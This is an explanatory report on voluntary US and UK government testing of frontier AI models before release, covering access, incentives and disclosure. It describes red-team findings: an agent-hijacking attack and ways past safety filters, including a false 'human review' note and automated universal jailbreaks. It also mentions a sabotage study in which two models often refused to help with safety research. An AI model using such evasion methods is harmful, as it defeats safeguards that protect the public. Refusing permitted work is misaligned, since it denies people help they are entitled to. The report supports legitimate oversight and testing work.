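# Voluntary Government Testing of AI Models Before Release, and Whether It Will Last

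## What is voluntary testing before release?

In pre-deployment testing, someone outside the company that trained an AI model tests it before the company releases it to customers or the public. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, known as developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In the US and the UK, a government body tests some of their models. No general law in either country requires developers to cooperate, so the government body tests only the models they agree to share.

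### The two government bodies

The American body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the renamed center was to focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). Most documents on the center's testing call it CAISI, so this report uses that name for every period.

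CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. The mandate names "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI also examines foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. Outside testing, it represents the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. It is formally an independent division of the department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

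The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has evaluated frontier models since November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its remit is wider. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the change of name, it listed four areas:

- misuse, above all chemical, biological and cyber misuse
- effects on society, such as manipulation of people's beliefs
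- autonomous action that might limit human oversight
- the strength of the safeguards that developers put around their models

Autonomous action is the area closest to what researchers call loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot oversee or stop. An AISI study from April 2026, which the website Nexairi summarizes, tested for this by putting four models, including a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in realistic settings where they could have secretly sabotaged AI safety research. The researchers confirmed no case of sabotage, though two of the models often openly refused to help with the research. NIST does not list loss of control among the risks CAISI covers.

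Developers run the same broad kinds of test themselves, with full access to the model and far more time. But they lack independence, because they choose which risks to look for and stand to lose money if they find them. Private evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research provide some of that independence, and Anthropic names METR, AISI and CAISI as outside testers in its public list of commitments. A government mostly adds secret knowledge. An evaluator who knows how actual weapons programs or hacking groups work can write better tests, and private firms can't get much of that information. The government also learns something for its own planning, whatever the developer does with the results.

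A test can show that evaluators found a dangerous ability, or that they looked for one for a given number of days, with a given level of access, and did not find it. The result is not a license to release the model. The UK AI Security Institute considered the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe.

### One test, step by step

In choosing which models to test, AISI has aimed for those likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of training computation as a rough guide. But outside evaluators usually learn that a model is coming from its developer, which gives the developer its first chance to control what gets tested. If the developer describes a new model as a minor update, or keeps it internal (using it without releasing it), evaluators may never ask to test it.

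The request normally falls under a standing agreement, often a memorandum of understanding, which states in general terms what the two sides intend to do. A developer can decline to sign one, and can probably also sign and then withhold a particular model without legal consequence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the American memoranda, which carry no penalty for a breach, with a California bill of the same year that would have imposed penalties.

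Short of refusing a test, a developer can narrow it most by limiting evaluators' access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three grades. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts, usually through a programming interface, and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model, including its internal activations and the ability to train it further. External evaluators often get only black-box access.

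The developer also chooses whether to give evaluators a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with its refusals or filters weakened. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, and a test of the ordinary version would then miss that ability. The danger would appear later, when someone found a way around the refusal. Evaluators therefore want both versions, the reduced-safeguard one to measure what the model can do and the ordinary one to measure how well its safeguards work.

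In the US, evaluators can also work in classified settings. Some of the most useful test material describes specific paths to harm and specific adversaries, and officials cannot put it on an ordinary network.

Developers have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators deep access. Charnock and colleagues point out that such an evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of a safeguard's weak points, that one who works with several companies could carry know-how between them, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time. They think controls used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and on-site document rooms, would address most of these problems.

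The test itself can take days or weeks. AISI described a pilot scheme with three tiers, in which a worrying result at one tier triggers the next:

| Tier | What evaluators do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated question sets and tasks across many areas | A few days for the tests; 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Hand-built attempts to draw out the model's full ability, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
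| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of human users | Several weeks |

The automated tests include puzzles in which the model, given software tools, must break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden text. In red-teaming, specialists attack the model or its safeguards as an adversary would. The studies of human users compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies provide the most direct evidence on misuse, but they take the longest.

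The developer's release date limits how thorough the testing can be. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under AISI's own scheme, that is enough time to run the automated tests, but not to fully check and write up the results or follow a surprising one into the higher tiers. AISI has probably become faster since it wrote the scheme, and it could reuse work from earlier Claude models. Still, a developer that wants a shallow test can get one by sending the model late, without refusing anything.

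Evaluators report their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and whether to release. CAISI has no veto under the American agreements as publicly described. NIST refers to "feedback", "potential safety improvements" and "voluntary product improvements". If the developer makes changes, the evaluators may test again, and this can happen many times.

Publication is the last step, and it often doesn't happen. In December 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and a longer technical report. Such reports have not become routine. The recent model assessments on CAISI's list of publications at NIST are all of Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. CAISI produced one of these, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber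 Capabilities* (2026), jointly with AISI. The American public can therefore read more about its government's findings on Chinese models than on American ones. AISI has published an overview of two years of results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and sometimes publicizes a single test. Its April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, and the UK technology secretary said it drew interest from other governments, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

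### What CAISI and the developers have agreed

The U.S. AI Safety Institute made the first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum would give the institute access to the company's "major new models" before and after public release. The institute and each company would also jointly research how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

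On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the best public source on how the system works now. Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research, and testing can take place in classified environments. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

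CAISI reported in the announcement that it had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. The preceding sentence mentions evaluations before release, assessments after release and "other research", so "such evaluations" may include all three. The total is therefore only an upper limit on the number of pre-release tests up to that date, and the actual number could be much lower. CAISI did not break the total down by developer or year.

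The other statement is that the new agreements build on earlier partnerships "which have been renegotiated" to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* applied "renegotiated" to the three new agreements, while the trade publication MeriTalk applied it to the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's reading fits the grammar better, and it fits the history, since the center had already announced the 2024 partnerships. If it is right, all five developers now work under terms that the current administration shaped, and the 2024 description may be out of date for OpenAI and Anthropic.

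The terms themselves are mostly secret. The government has not disclosed the details of the agreements or what it expects to happen to a model that does badly. From the announcements alone, nobody outside can tell:

- which models count as "major"
- how many days before release CAISI must receive one
- whether a developer has to supply a reduced-safeguard version or just usually does
- who decides whether a result becomes public
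- how either side can end the arrangement

Developers may have less freedom in some respects at each step of a test than they seem to, if the unpublished text restricts them. They may also have more.

The UK's arrangements are similarly loose. In a review of its year, the UK AI Security Institute described a research partnership with Google DeepMind and broader memoranda between the UK government and Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. The memoranda all include commitments to work with the institute. A research partnership is a weaker commitment than a promise to hand over every new model before release.

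### What testing has achieved

The fullest public evidence comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described a year or so of work with both governments.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. At first, CAISI's experts thought the product's defenses made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then found that a skilled attacker could have combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent to take remote control of the computer systems it could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time when they demonstrated it. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI reporting it.

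AISI's work with OpenAI was slower and involved repeated rounds of testing and fixes. From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with reduced safeguards, internal policy documents and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally ban an account for such behavior. The teams met about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI believed by the end that the full system had become substantially stronger, and that anyone trying to build a general method of attack would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban them before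 they succeeded.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar experience. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both governments tested several versions of its classifiers, which are separate filters that screen conversations for attempts to get dangerous help. They found a range of ways past the filters, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched particular weaknesses, and in one case it decided a patch would not be enough and rebuilt the underlying design. The company credited much of this to the deep access it gave the testers. They had models with protections ranging from none to full, and live scores from the filters that showed how close each attempt came to getting through.

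These results are specific, and outside testers do seem to have found things the developers had missed, but almost all the detail comes from the companies. The governments' accounts, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, are a few paragraphs each and refer readers to the company posts. They support the general story but add no findings. No one listed the flaws that remained unfixed, if there were any.

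Testing before release accounts for only part of these results. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used that access to learn how the system worked, but it did its red-teaming on the released product. AISI's work with OpenAI continued through two launches, and OpenAI concluded that continuing collaboration can yield more than one-off tests before a launch. All four accounts concern repairs to safeguards or product security, and in none of them did a government's finding delay or stop a release. The 2025 record is therefore good evidence that government testers can help a willing developer fix its product, but it offers almost no evidence about what happens when they find a problem the developer cannot fix on schedule.

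### Three meanings of "voluntary"

Governments and developers both call these arrangements voluntary, and the word covers at least three different situations.

In the plainest sense, testing is voluntary when the developer is free to refuse it. The developer shares a model because it sees some benefit, and it could stop at any time and lose only that benefit. As written, the American memoranda of 2024 fit this description. Such access can be generous, as it was in 2025, but it lasts only as long as the reasons for it. A government that relies on it can lose it, as the UK did in September 2026.

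"Voluntary" can also describe a request backed by a possible penalty. No law compels the developer to comply, but it has reason to think that refusing would hurt it, perhaps by losing it a government contract or a regulator's goodwill, or by bringing on a stricter law. Such requests are hard to identify from outside because nobody has to state the threat. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 illustrates this difficulty. Under the order, participating developers make certain models available to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The order is voluntary in form, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the resulting testing framework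 in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that a records request produced 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out.

In the remaining sense, a developer chooses whether to make a promise, but the promise is enforceable once made, as with an ordinary contract. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this. Developers choose whether to sign it, and those that do must then give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. A binding promise can still be weak if its terms are vague, and Charnock and colleagues complain that the code does not define what "appropriate" means in practice.

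An arrangement can move from one of these situations to another without any change to its text. A memorandum that a developer signed freely becomes a request backed by a penalty once officials start to punish developers that leave. A developer that is free to choose is likely to keep participating while testing is easy and useful to it, but less likely to do so when a test threatens an important launch. A developer under pressure is likely to participate for as long as the officials applying the pressure care about testing. An enforceable promise could last even when a test threatens a launch or officials lose interest, if somebody is willing to enforce it.

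### How to tell whether sharing lasts

A developer that wants to withdraw from testing has little reason to announce it, because it can stay in the program and share less. Checking whether sharing has lasted therefore requires four separate measures.

The share of major releases tested is the fraction of a developer's major models released in a given period that government evaluators received before release. CAISI's figure of more than 40 evaluations can't be converted into this share because it may include evaluations done after release, and it comes without the total number of major releases. Any such share also depends on which models count as major, and it excludes internal models, which may be the developer's most capable.

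The time given for testing is the number of working days between when evaluators can start on a near-final version of the model and its release. Charnock and colleagues found that some evaluators got no access before release, some got less than a week, and some got more than 20 working days. By AISI's tiers, less than about two weeks is too short to fully follow up an alarming result. Testing will probably take longer as models take on longer tasks, so a fixed number of days can become less adequate over time.

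Depth of access covers both the model and information about it. The grades from black-box to white-box describe part of this. Depth also depends on whether evaluators get a version with reduced safeguards, whether they see the developer's own test results, and how much they learn about the safeguards. The access OpenAI and Anthropic gave in 2025 is a fair benchmark for good access, at least for testing safeguards.

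Results may appear in a full technical report by the evaluators, as with o1, in a paragraph of the developer's own release documents, or not at all. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon would itself be dangerous. But evaluators can publish which model they tested, for how long, with what access and what they broadly concluded, without revealing anything an attacker could use. When they do not, outsiders have to trust the developer or the government on the other three measures.

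## Why do developers share models when no law requires it?

Handing an unreleased model to a government takes time and exposes some of a developer's secrets. A developer that does so without a legal duty presumably expects to get back more than it gives up. That judgment can be written as a sum. Sharing pays when

F + G + R > D + S + L

Each letter stands for an amount of money, measured against what would happen if the developer kept the model to itself:

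- F is the value of flaws that evaluators find before release
- G is the expected cost of government action that the developer avoids by sharing
- R is the trust it gains with customers and investors
- D is the cost of delay
- S is the expected loss from leaks
- L is the added legal exposure

An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a government order would cost a developer $2 billion, and sharing lowers the chance of that order by eight percentage points, G is $160 million.

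The figures in this table are fictional and show only how the terms interact.

| Invented example, in millions of dollars | F | G | R | D | S | L | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest model, full test | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| More dangerous model, full test | 40 | 160 | 20 | 160 | 50 | 60 | −50 |
| More dangerous model, delay cost halved | 40 | 160 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
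| More dangerous model, shallow test | 10 | 140 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

Every term is larger for the more dangerous model. Evaluators have more to find, and a government has more reason to act against a developer that refuses. But a late launch, a leak or a lawsuit would also cost more. Benefits rise from 70 to 220 and costs rise from 45 to 270, so a gain of 25 from sharing becomes a loss of 50. Halving the cost of delay turns that loss into a gain of 30. Raising G from 160 to 220 would also make sharing worthwhile, even if testing were no faster. Because danger raises both benefits and costs, whether sharing will last depends on which terms grow fastest, and theory alone can't settle that.

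Developers choose how much to share as well as whether to share, so the last row shows a shallow test, perhaps a few days of black-box access. Such a test finds less, but officials and customers mostly see that the developer took part, so G and R barely fall, while all three costs drop sharply. On these numbers, the shallow test is the developer's best option by a wide margin.

### What a developer gets back

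Developers publicly explain their sharing mostly as a way to find flaws. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said that testing for risks to national security and public safety requires expertise "uniquely held" by bodies such as CAISI and AISI, according to UC Today's *The New Standard*. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a similar reason in September 2025, and their results support it. OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse went through more than 5,000 hours of testing outside AISI's work, yet AISI still found product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Anthropic learned from government testers that a false note claiming human review could get a request past its filters entirely. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak attack into a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats safeguards across many kinds of harmful request.

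F is clearly above zero, but its size is unknown because neither company put a price on these discoveries. F also covers only the losses that the developer would bear. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent because an attacker could have used them against its customers. If a model instead helped someone build a biological weapon, strangers would suffer most of the harm, and the developer would be affected only through lawsuits, lost business or government action. F therefore probably understates the value of tests for the rarest and worst harms, where government expertise matters most.

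Accurate testing has another commercial use. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with more time and access can avoid false alarms as well as missed dangers. A developer that can rely on a reassuring result may be able to release its model with fewer restrictions.

Developers talk less about wanting to head off regulation, but outsiders often put this motive first. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw the continued sharing by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as part of an attempt to keep strict American and British rules away. The timing of the 2026 agreements fits that reading. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed as the White House was moving toward more oversight, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from its earlier emphasis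 on fast innovation without guardrails. But the timing would also fit if the developers had become more worried about their models.

OpenAI's lobbying is better evidence because it shows which government actions the company wants to avoid. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), praised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois for their common core but warned against a "patchwork" of state rules. Lehane wanted the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger CAISI, and thought states should not conduct highly technical reviews. This arrangement would suit a company that already works with CAISI, because it could keep a familiar tester and avoid several unfamiliar ones.

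But in the same essay, Lehane called for federal requirements on independent audits, incident reporting, security and whistleblower protection. OpenAI therefore wanted to avoid unpredictable and overlapping government action, rather than government action in general.

Anthropic's experience is the best evidence that sharing models gives developers limited protection. The company had an agreement with the American center, CAISI, from August 2024. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In June, the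 Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, imposed export restrictions that led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Cooperating on testing clearly did not win Anthropic general goodwill in Washington. It may still have made the government's actions milder or shorter, but outsiders can't check that. Anthropic itself sees its reputation for caution as a political risk. In its S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public, it warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety positions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

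The hope of avoiding a strict law has another weakness as an incentive. If voluntary testing persuades Congress that it doesn't need to pass one, every developer benefits, including any that never shared a model. Each developer would therefore prefer to leave the sharing to its rivals. Only penalties aimed at a particular company, such as a lost contract or an order against its model, give that company its own reason to take part.

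The remaining benefit is trust, which almost every company announcement mentions. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* called rigorous testing essential to "building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". OpenAI listed greater adoption of AI among the results of its work with the two governments. Developers also cite outside tests in their system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Charnock and colleagues say developers increasingly use outside results to show governments and others that a model is safe enough to release.

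The evidence that trust brings in money is weaker. When OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the governments, neither named a customer that bought a product because of it. Anthropic's S-1 provides some indirect evidence. According to Nolan, the company warned that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protections. If customers react that way when a government condemns a developer, some of them probably also care when a government works closely with one. Investors may care too. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies in September 2026 as trying to show Wall Street fast growth while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A government dispute just before an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares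 to the public, could be very expensive.

### What sharing costs

Delay is probably the largest cost for a leading developer. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or roughly $180 million a day. If a new model would raise that revenue by a tenth, a two-week delay, about the upper end of AISI's standard tier, would postpone or lose around $250 million in sales. Some of that money would arrive later anyway, and the company would save the cost of serving those customers in the meantime. A figure in the low hundreds of millions still seems reasonable for an important launch, and it would grow with the company's revenue.

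Delay counts toward D only if testing causes it. Developers sometimes hold a model back for their own reasons, and evaluators can then test it with little added delay. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested model delays twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site on OpenAI's restructuring.

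The 2025 collaborations apparently caused little or no delay, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported postponing a launch. They mainly took staff time, in amounts that were modest for companies of that size. OpenAI built custom configurations for AISI, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the government teams during critical phases.

By mid-2026 the downside of sharing models had become more visible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the Trump administration had asked for this, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). Three weeks later Lehane politely complained that the government was testing models before it had finished its testing framework, and asked for a "consistent and repeatable" process. Uncertainty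 adds to D because a company that doesn't know how long a test will take can't safely promise customers a release date. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that sudden government intervention could have a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to an order like the one Anthropic had received.

A staged release lets a company sell most of a product while outsiders examine the most dangerous part, so it gives up much less revenue than if it held back the whole model. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly in September 2026 while at first limiting the most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. This approach works only if the company can separate the dangerous ability from the rest.

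Leaks are a concern because evaluators receive sensitive information. Anthropic gave government testers the design of its safeguards and a list of known vulnerabilities, which would be extremely useful to an attacker. Evaluators can also learn trade secrets without the model's internal files. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and architecture. They consider leaks unlikely, but even a 0.5% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $50 million, and the possible loss rises with the model's value. Secure access methods can reduce the chance of a leak without limiting what evaluators can test.

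L arises because a test can leave a written record that the developer knew of a danger, and someone the model later harms might use that record in court. Developers' own testing already produces many such records, so L includes only what the government's work adds. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and perhaps the whole insurance industry couldn't either. A developer without enough insurance would have to pay large claims itself, up to the value of the entire company.

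Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned lawsuits when explaining its government partnerships in 2025. Lehane came closer to the subject in 2026, arguing that a stronger CAISI could move frontier safety toward preventing harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". This may simply be a preference for prevention. A developer might also hope that federal testing would partly replace liability, in which case a larger government role would reduce L. That interpretation is speculative, because Lehane did not ask for legal protection in exchange for testing.

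Companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. Charnock and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, but the inference applies only to the kind of access companies have actually chosen. A developer that gives evaluators four days of black-box access has shown that it finds that much access worthwhile, but it might refuse four weeks of full access to the same model.

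### Does silence give a developer away?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that sellers will disclose what they know even if no law requires it. The argument assumes that sellers know the quality of their products and can prove it at no cost, that they can stay silent but cannot lie, and that buyers know all this.

Suppose developers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay more for safer models. If every developer stays silent, customers assume each model has the average score, 50. Any developer with a score above 50 then gains by publishing it. Once those developers have published, only scores below 50 remain hidden, and customers lower their guess for a silent developer to 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing. The same reasoning repeats until almost everyone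 has disclosed, and customers treat silence as a sign of the worst possible score. Economists call this unraveling.

Several of the argument's assumptions do not hold for government testing of AI models. If they did, sharing would be very durable. Every developer would want a government test and would publish the result, because customers would assume the worst about any developer that did not.

Outsiders usually can't tell which models the government has tested. A silent developer may be hiding a bad result, or it may have no result to hide. Suppose evaluators have tested half of all models and customers cannot tell which half. Customers who see a silent model then have to average over the untested models, whose typical score is 50, and the tested ones with poor scores. Let *t* be the score at which a tested developer is indifferent between publishing and silence, as a fraction of 100. Customers'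 guess about silent models must equal *t*, which gives

*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0

and so *t* is about 0.41. A tested developer with a score below 41 does better by staying silent and letting customers think evaluators may never have tested its model. Unraveling stops well before the end. CAISI's bare total of completed evaluations leaves customers in roughly this position.

Costs also stop the process early. In the earlier case where every developer has a score, suppose that testing and publishing together cost as much as a developer would gain from 10 extra points of perceived safety. Developers with scores below 20 then stay silent. Customers guess that a silent model has a score of 10, and a developer with a score of 20 would be left with the equivalent of 10 after paying to disclose. If the cost rises to 50 points, no developer gains by disclosing. Since D, S and L probably rise with a model's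 danger, disclosure may be least attractive for the models that customers most need to know about.

Unraveling also requires statements that outsiders can verify, and they can verify very little about recent American tests. CAISI stopped making its reports public, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A developer can still write in a system card that the government tested its model, but if CAISI publishes nothing, developers with good and mediocre results can write nearly the same sentence.

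Customers also may not always treat a frightening result as bad news, and the Grossman–Milgrom argument holds only if everyone agrees on which results are good. When OpenAI announced Astra's coming release, it also announced that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A finding that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers is a warning, but it also shows customers that the model is powerful, which may attract those who want the most capable one.

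A weaker version of unraveling probably does apply to the agreements themselves. CAISI announces who has signed, so everyone can see which frontier developers haven't, and signing requires little of them. Once OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all signed, a major American developer that didn't would have had to explain why. This pressure applies to what outsiders can see, so it gives developers a reason to sign but much less reason to send every model early or allow deep access.

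### The race problem

A developer's cost of delay depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two developers each have a model ready like the more dangerous one in the invented example. If one waits for testing while the other launches, the one that waits loses customers to its rival, and the delay costs it 160. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, and the delay costs each 80. The second column of this table shows what a developer gains if its rival also tests, and the third shows what it gains if the rival does not.

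| Net gain to one developer, in millions of dollars | Rival tests | Rival launches without testing |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 30 | −50 |
| It launches without testing | *x* | 0 |

Here *x* is what a developer gains by launching while its rival waits. If *x* is less than 30, each developer prefers to test if it expects the other to test, and to launch untested otherwise, so a promise that both believed could be enough to solve the problem. If *x* is more than 30, each developer does better by launching untested whatever the other does, and a promise would achieve little without a penalty for breaking it. The second case looks realistic, because a developer that waits alone loses an extra 80, mainly through customers who leave, and *x* exceeds 30 if its rival gains only a little over a third of that amount.

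Mowshowitz read Anthropic's S-1 as saying that the company would accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, whatever other developers do. On this reading, Anthropic would adopt the rest of "Pacing the Frontier", a proposal to slow frontier development, only if the whole industry did. Mowshowitz also noted the filing's claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to use its own AI to build better AI. This is one commentator's reading of a legal document, but it suggests that Anthropic considers the burden of outside scrutiny small enough to accept alone and the burden of slowing down too great.

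Rivals can take customers quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered poor for the industry, in a period when its models had lost ground to OpenAI's and others in practical quality. Such a setback would also hurt a listed company's share price. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, even if Anthropic believed waiting was right.

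The race problem affects some parts of testing much more than others. A developer can give evaluators a version of the model with reduced safeguards, or documents about its filters, without delaying its launch. It can also let them keep testing after release. Competition mainly affects how many days evaluators get before launch, and what the developer does if they find a problem it can't fix in that time.

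### The case that self-interest is enough

The optimistic forecast is based on how developers have behaved. The number with announced American testing agreements rose from two in 2024 to five in May 2026, while models became much more capable and the companies much more valuable. If danger and commercial pressure made testing unattractive, some developers should have begun to leave by then, but more joined. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. A company planning to escape scrutiny would have little reason to ask for a better-funded tester, unless it mainly wanted a federal body strong enough to displace state oversight.

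Several terms in the sum may also favor sharing more as models become more dangerous. F should rise steeply, since one missed flaw in a very capable model could lead to claims that no insurer can cover. G should rise as officials become more alarmed. Costs per test may fall as both sides gain experience. Anthropic found that evaluators who worked with its systems for a long time developed deeper expertise and could find more complex weaknesses. A team that already knows the safeguards doesn't have to spend the first week of a short test learning them.

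This view assumes that a serious accident would cost a developer more than a two-week delay, and that government testers sometimes find problems the developer missed. It doesn't assume that developers care about safety for its own sake, although many people who work for them do. Evidence from 2025 gives good support to the claim that testers sometimes find missed problems. A catastrophe would very likely cost more than a delay, but the delay is certain, while testing only slightly reduces the chance of an accident. If a test cuts that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, the accident would have to cost at least $160 billion to justify a delay costing $160 million.

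### The case that competition wears sharing down

The pessimistic forecast could come true even if no developer quits. Each can stay in the program and keep most of G and R while cutting the burdensome parts of the test, as in the last row of the invented example. Outsiders would see almost none of this as long as CAISI publishes nothing. Hersey reported similar complaints as early as 2025, when civil society groups worried that Google DeepMind was using a novel way of releasing models that failed to meet its safety commitments.

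On this view, the good record of 2025 is weak evidence about later years, because cooperation cost little then. Revenue has grown enormously since, so each day of delay now costs far more. F need not have grown with it, because most of the harm from a dangerous model would still fall on people outside the company. A developer may also think it unlikely to be punished for superficial testing. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration did not say how it would monitor them, ABC News reported.

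The rise from two agreements to five is good evidence that developers won't openly withdraw, at least in the US. It is poor evidence about the length and depth of tests, which developers have the most incentive to cut and about which public information is worst. The optimists are therefore more convincing about participation than about the quality of testing, where the pessimists have the better argument. If the pessimists are right, the first change should be fewer days of testing before launch, which government evaluators would notice long before outsiders did.

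## Has the UK kept its early access to new models?

The public has no full list of the American models that CAISI tested before release. The British record also has gaps, but it is longer, and it includes at least one major model that government testers did not get in time, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. The record begins with a promise that several developers may have made.

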